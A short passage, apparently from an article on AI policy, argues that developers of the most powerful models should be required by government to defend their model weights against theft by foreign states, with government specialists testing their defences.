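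The opposite argument applies to security. A foreign government that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the work without doing it, so protecting the weights helps preserve an American lead. Mitch and colleagues doubt that market incentives alone will lead developers to defend themselves against such capable attackers. Their government-enforced option would therefore require developers of the most powerful models to plan for such attacks, and would have government specialists try to break in.
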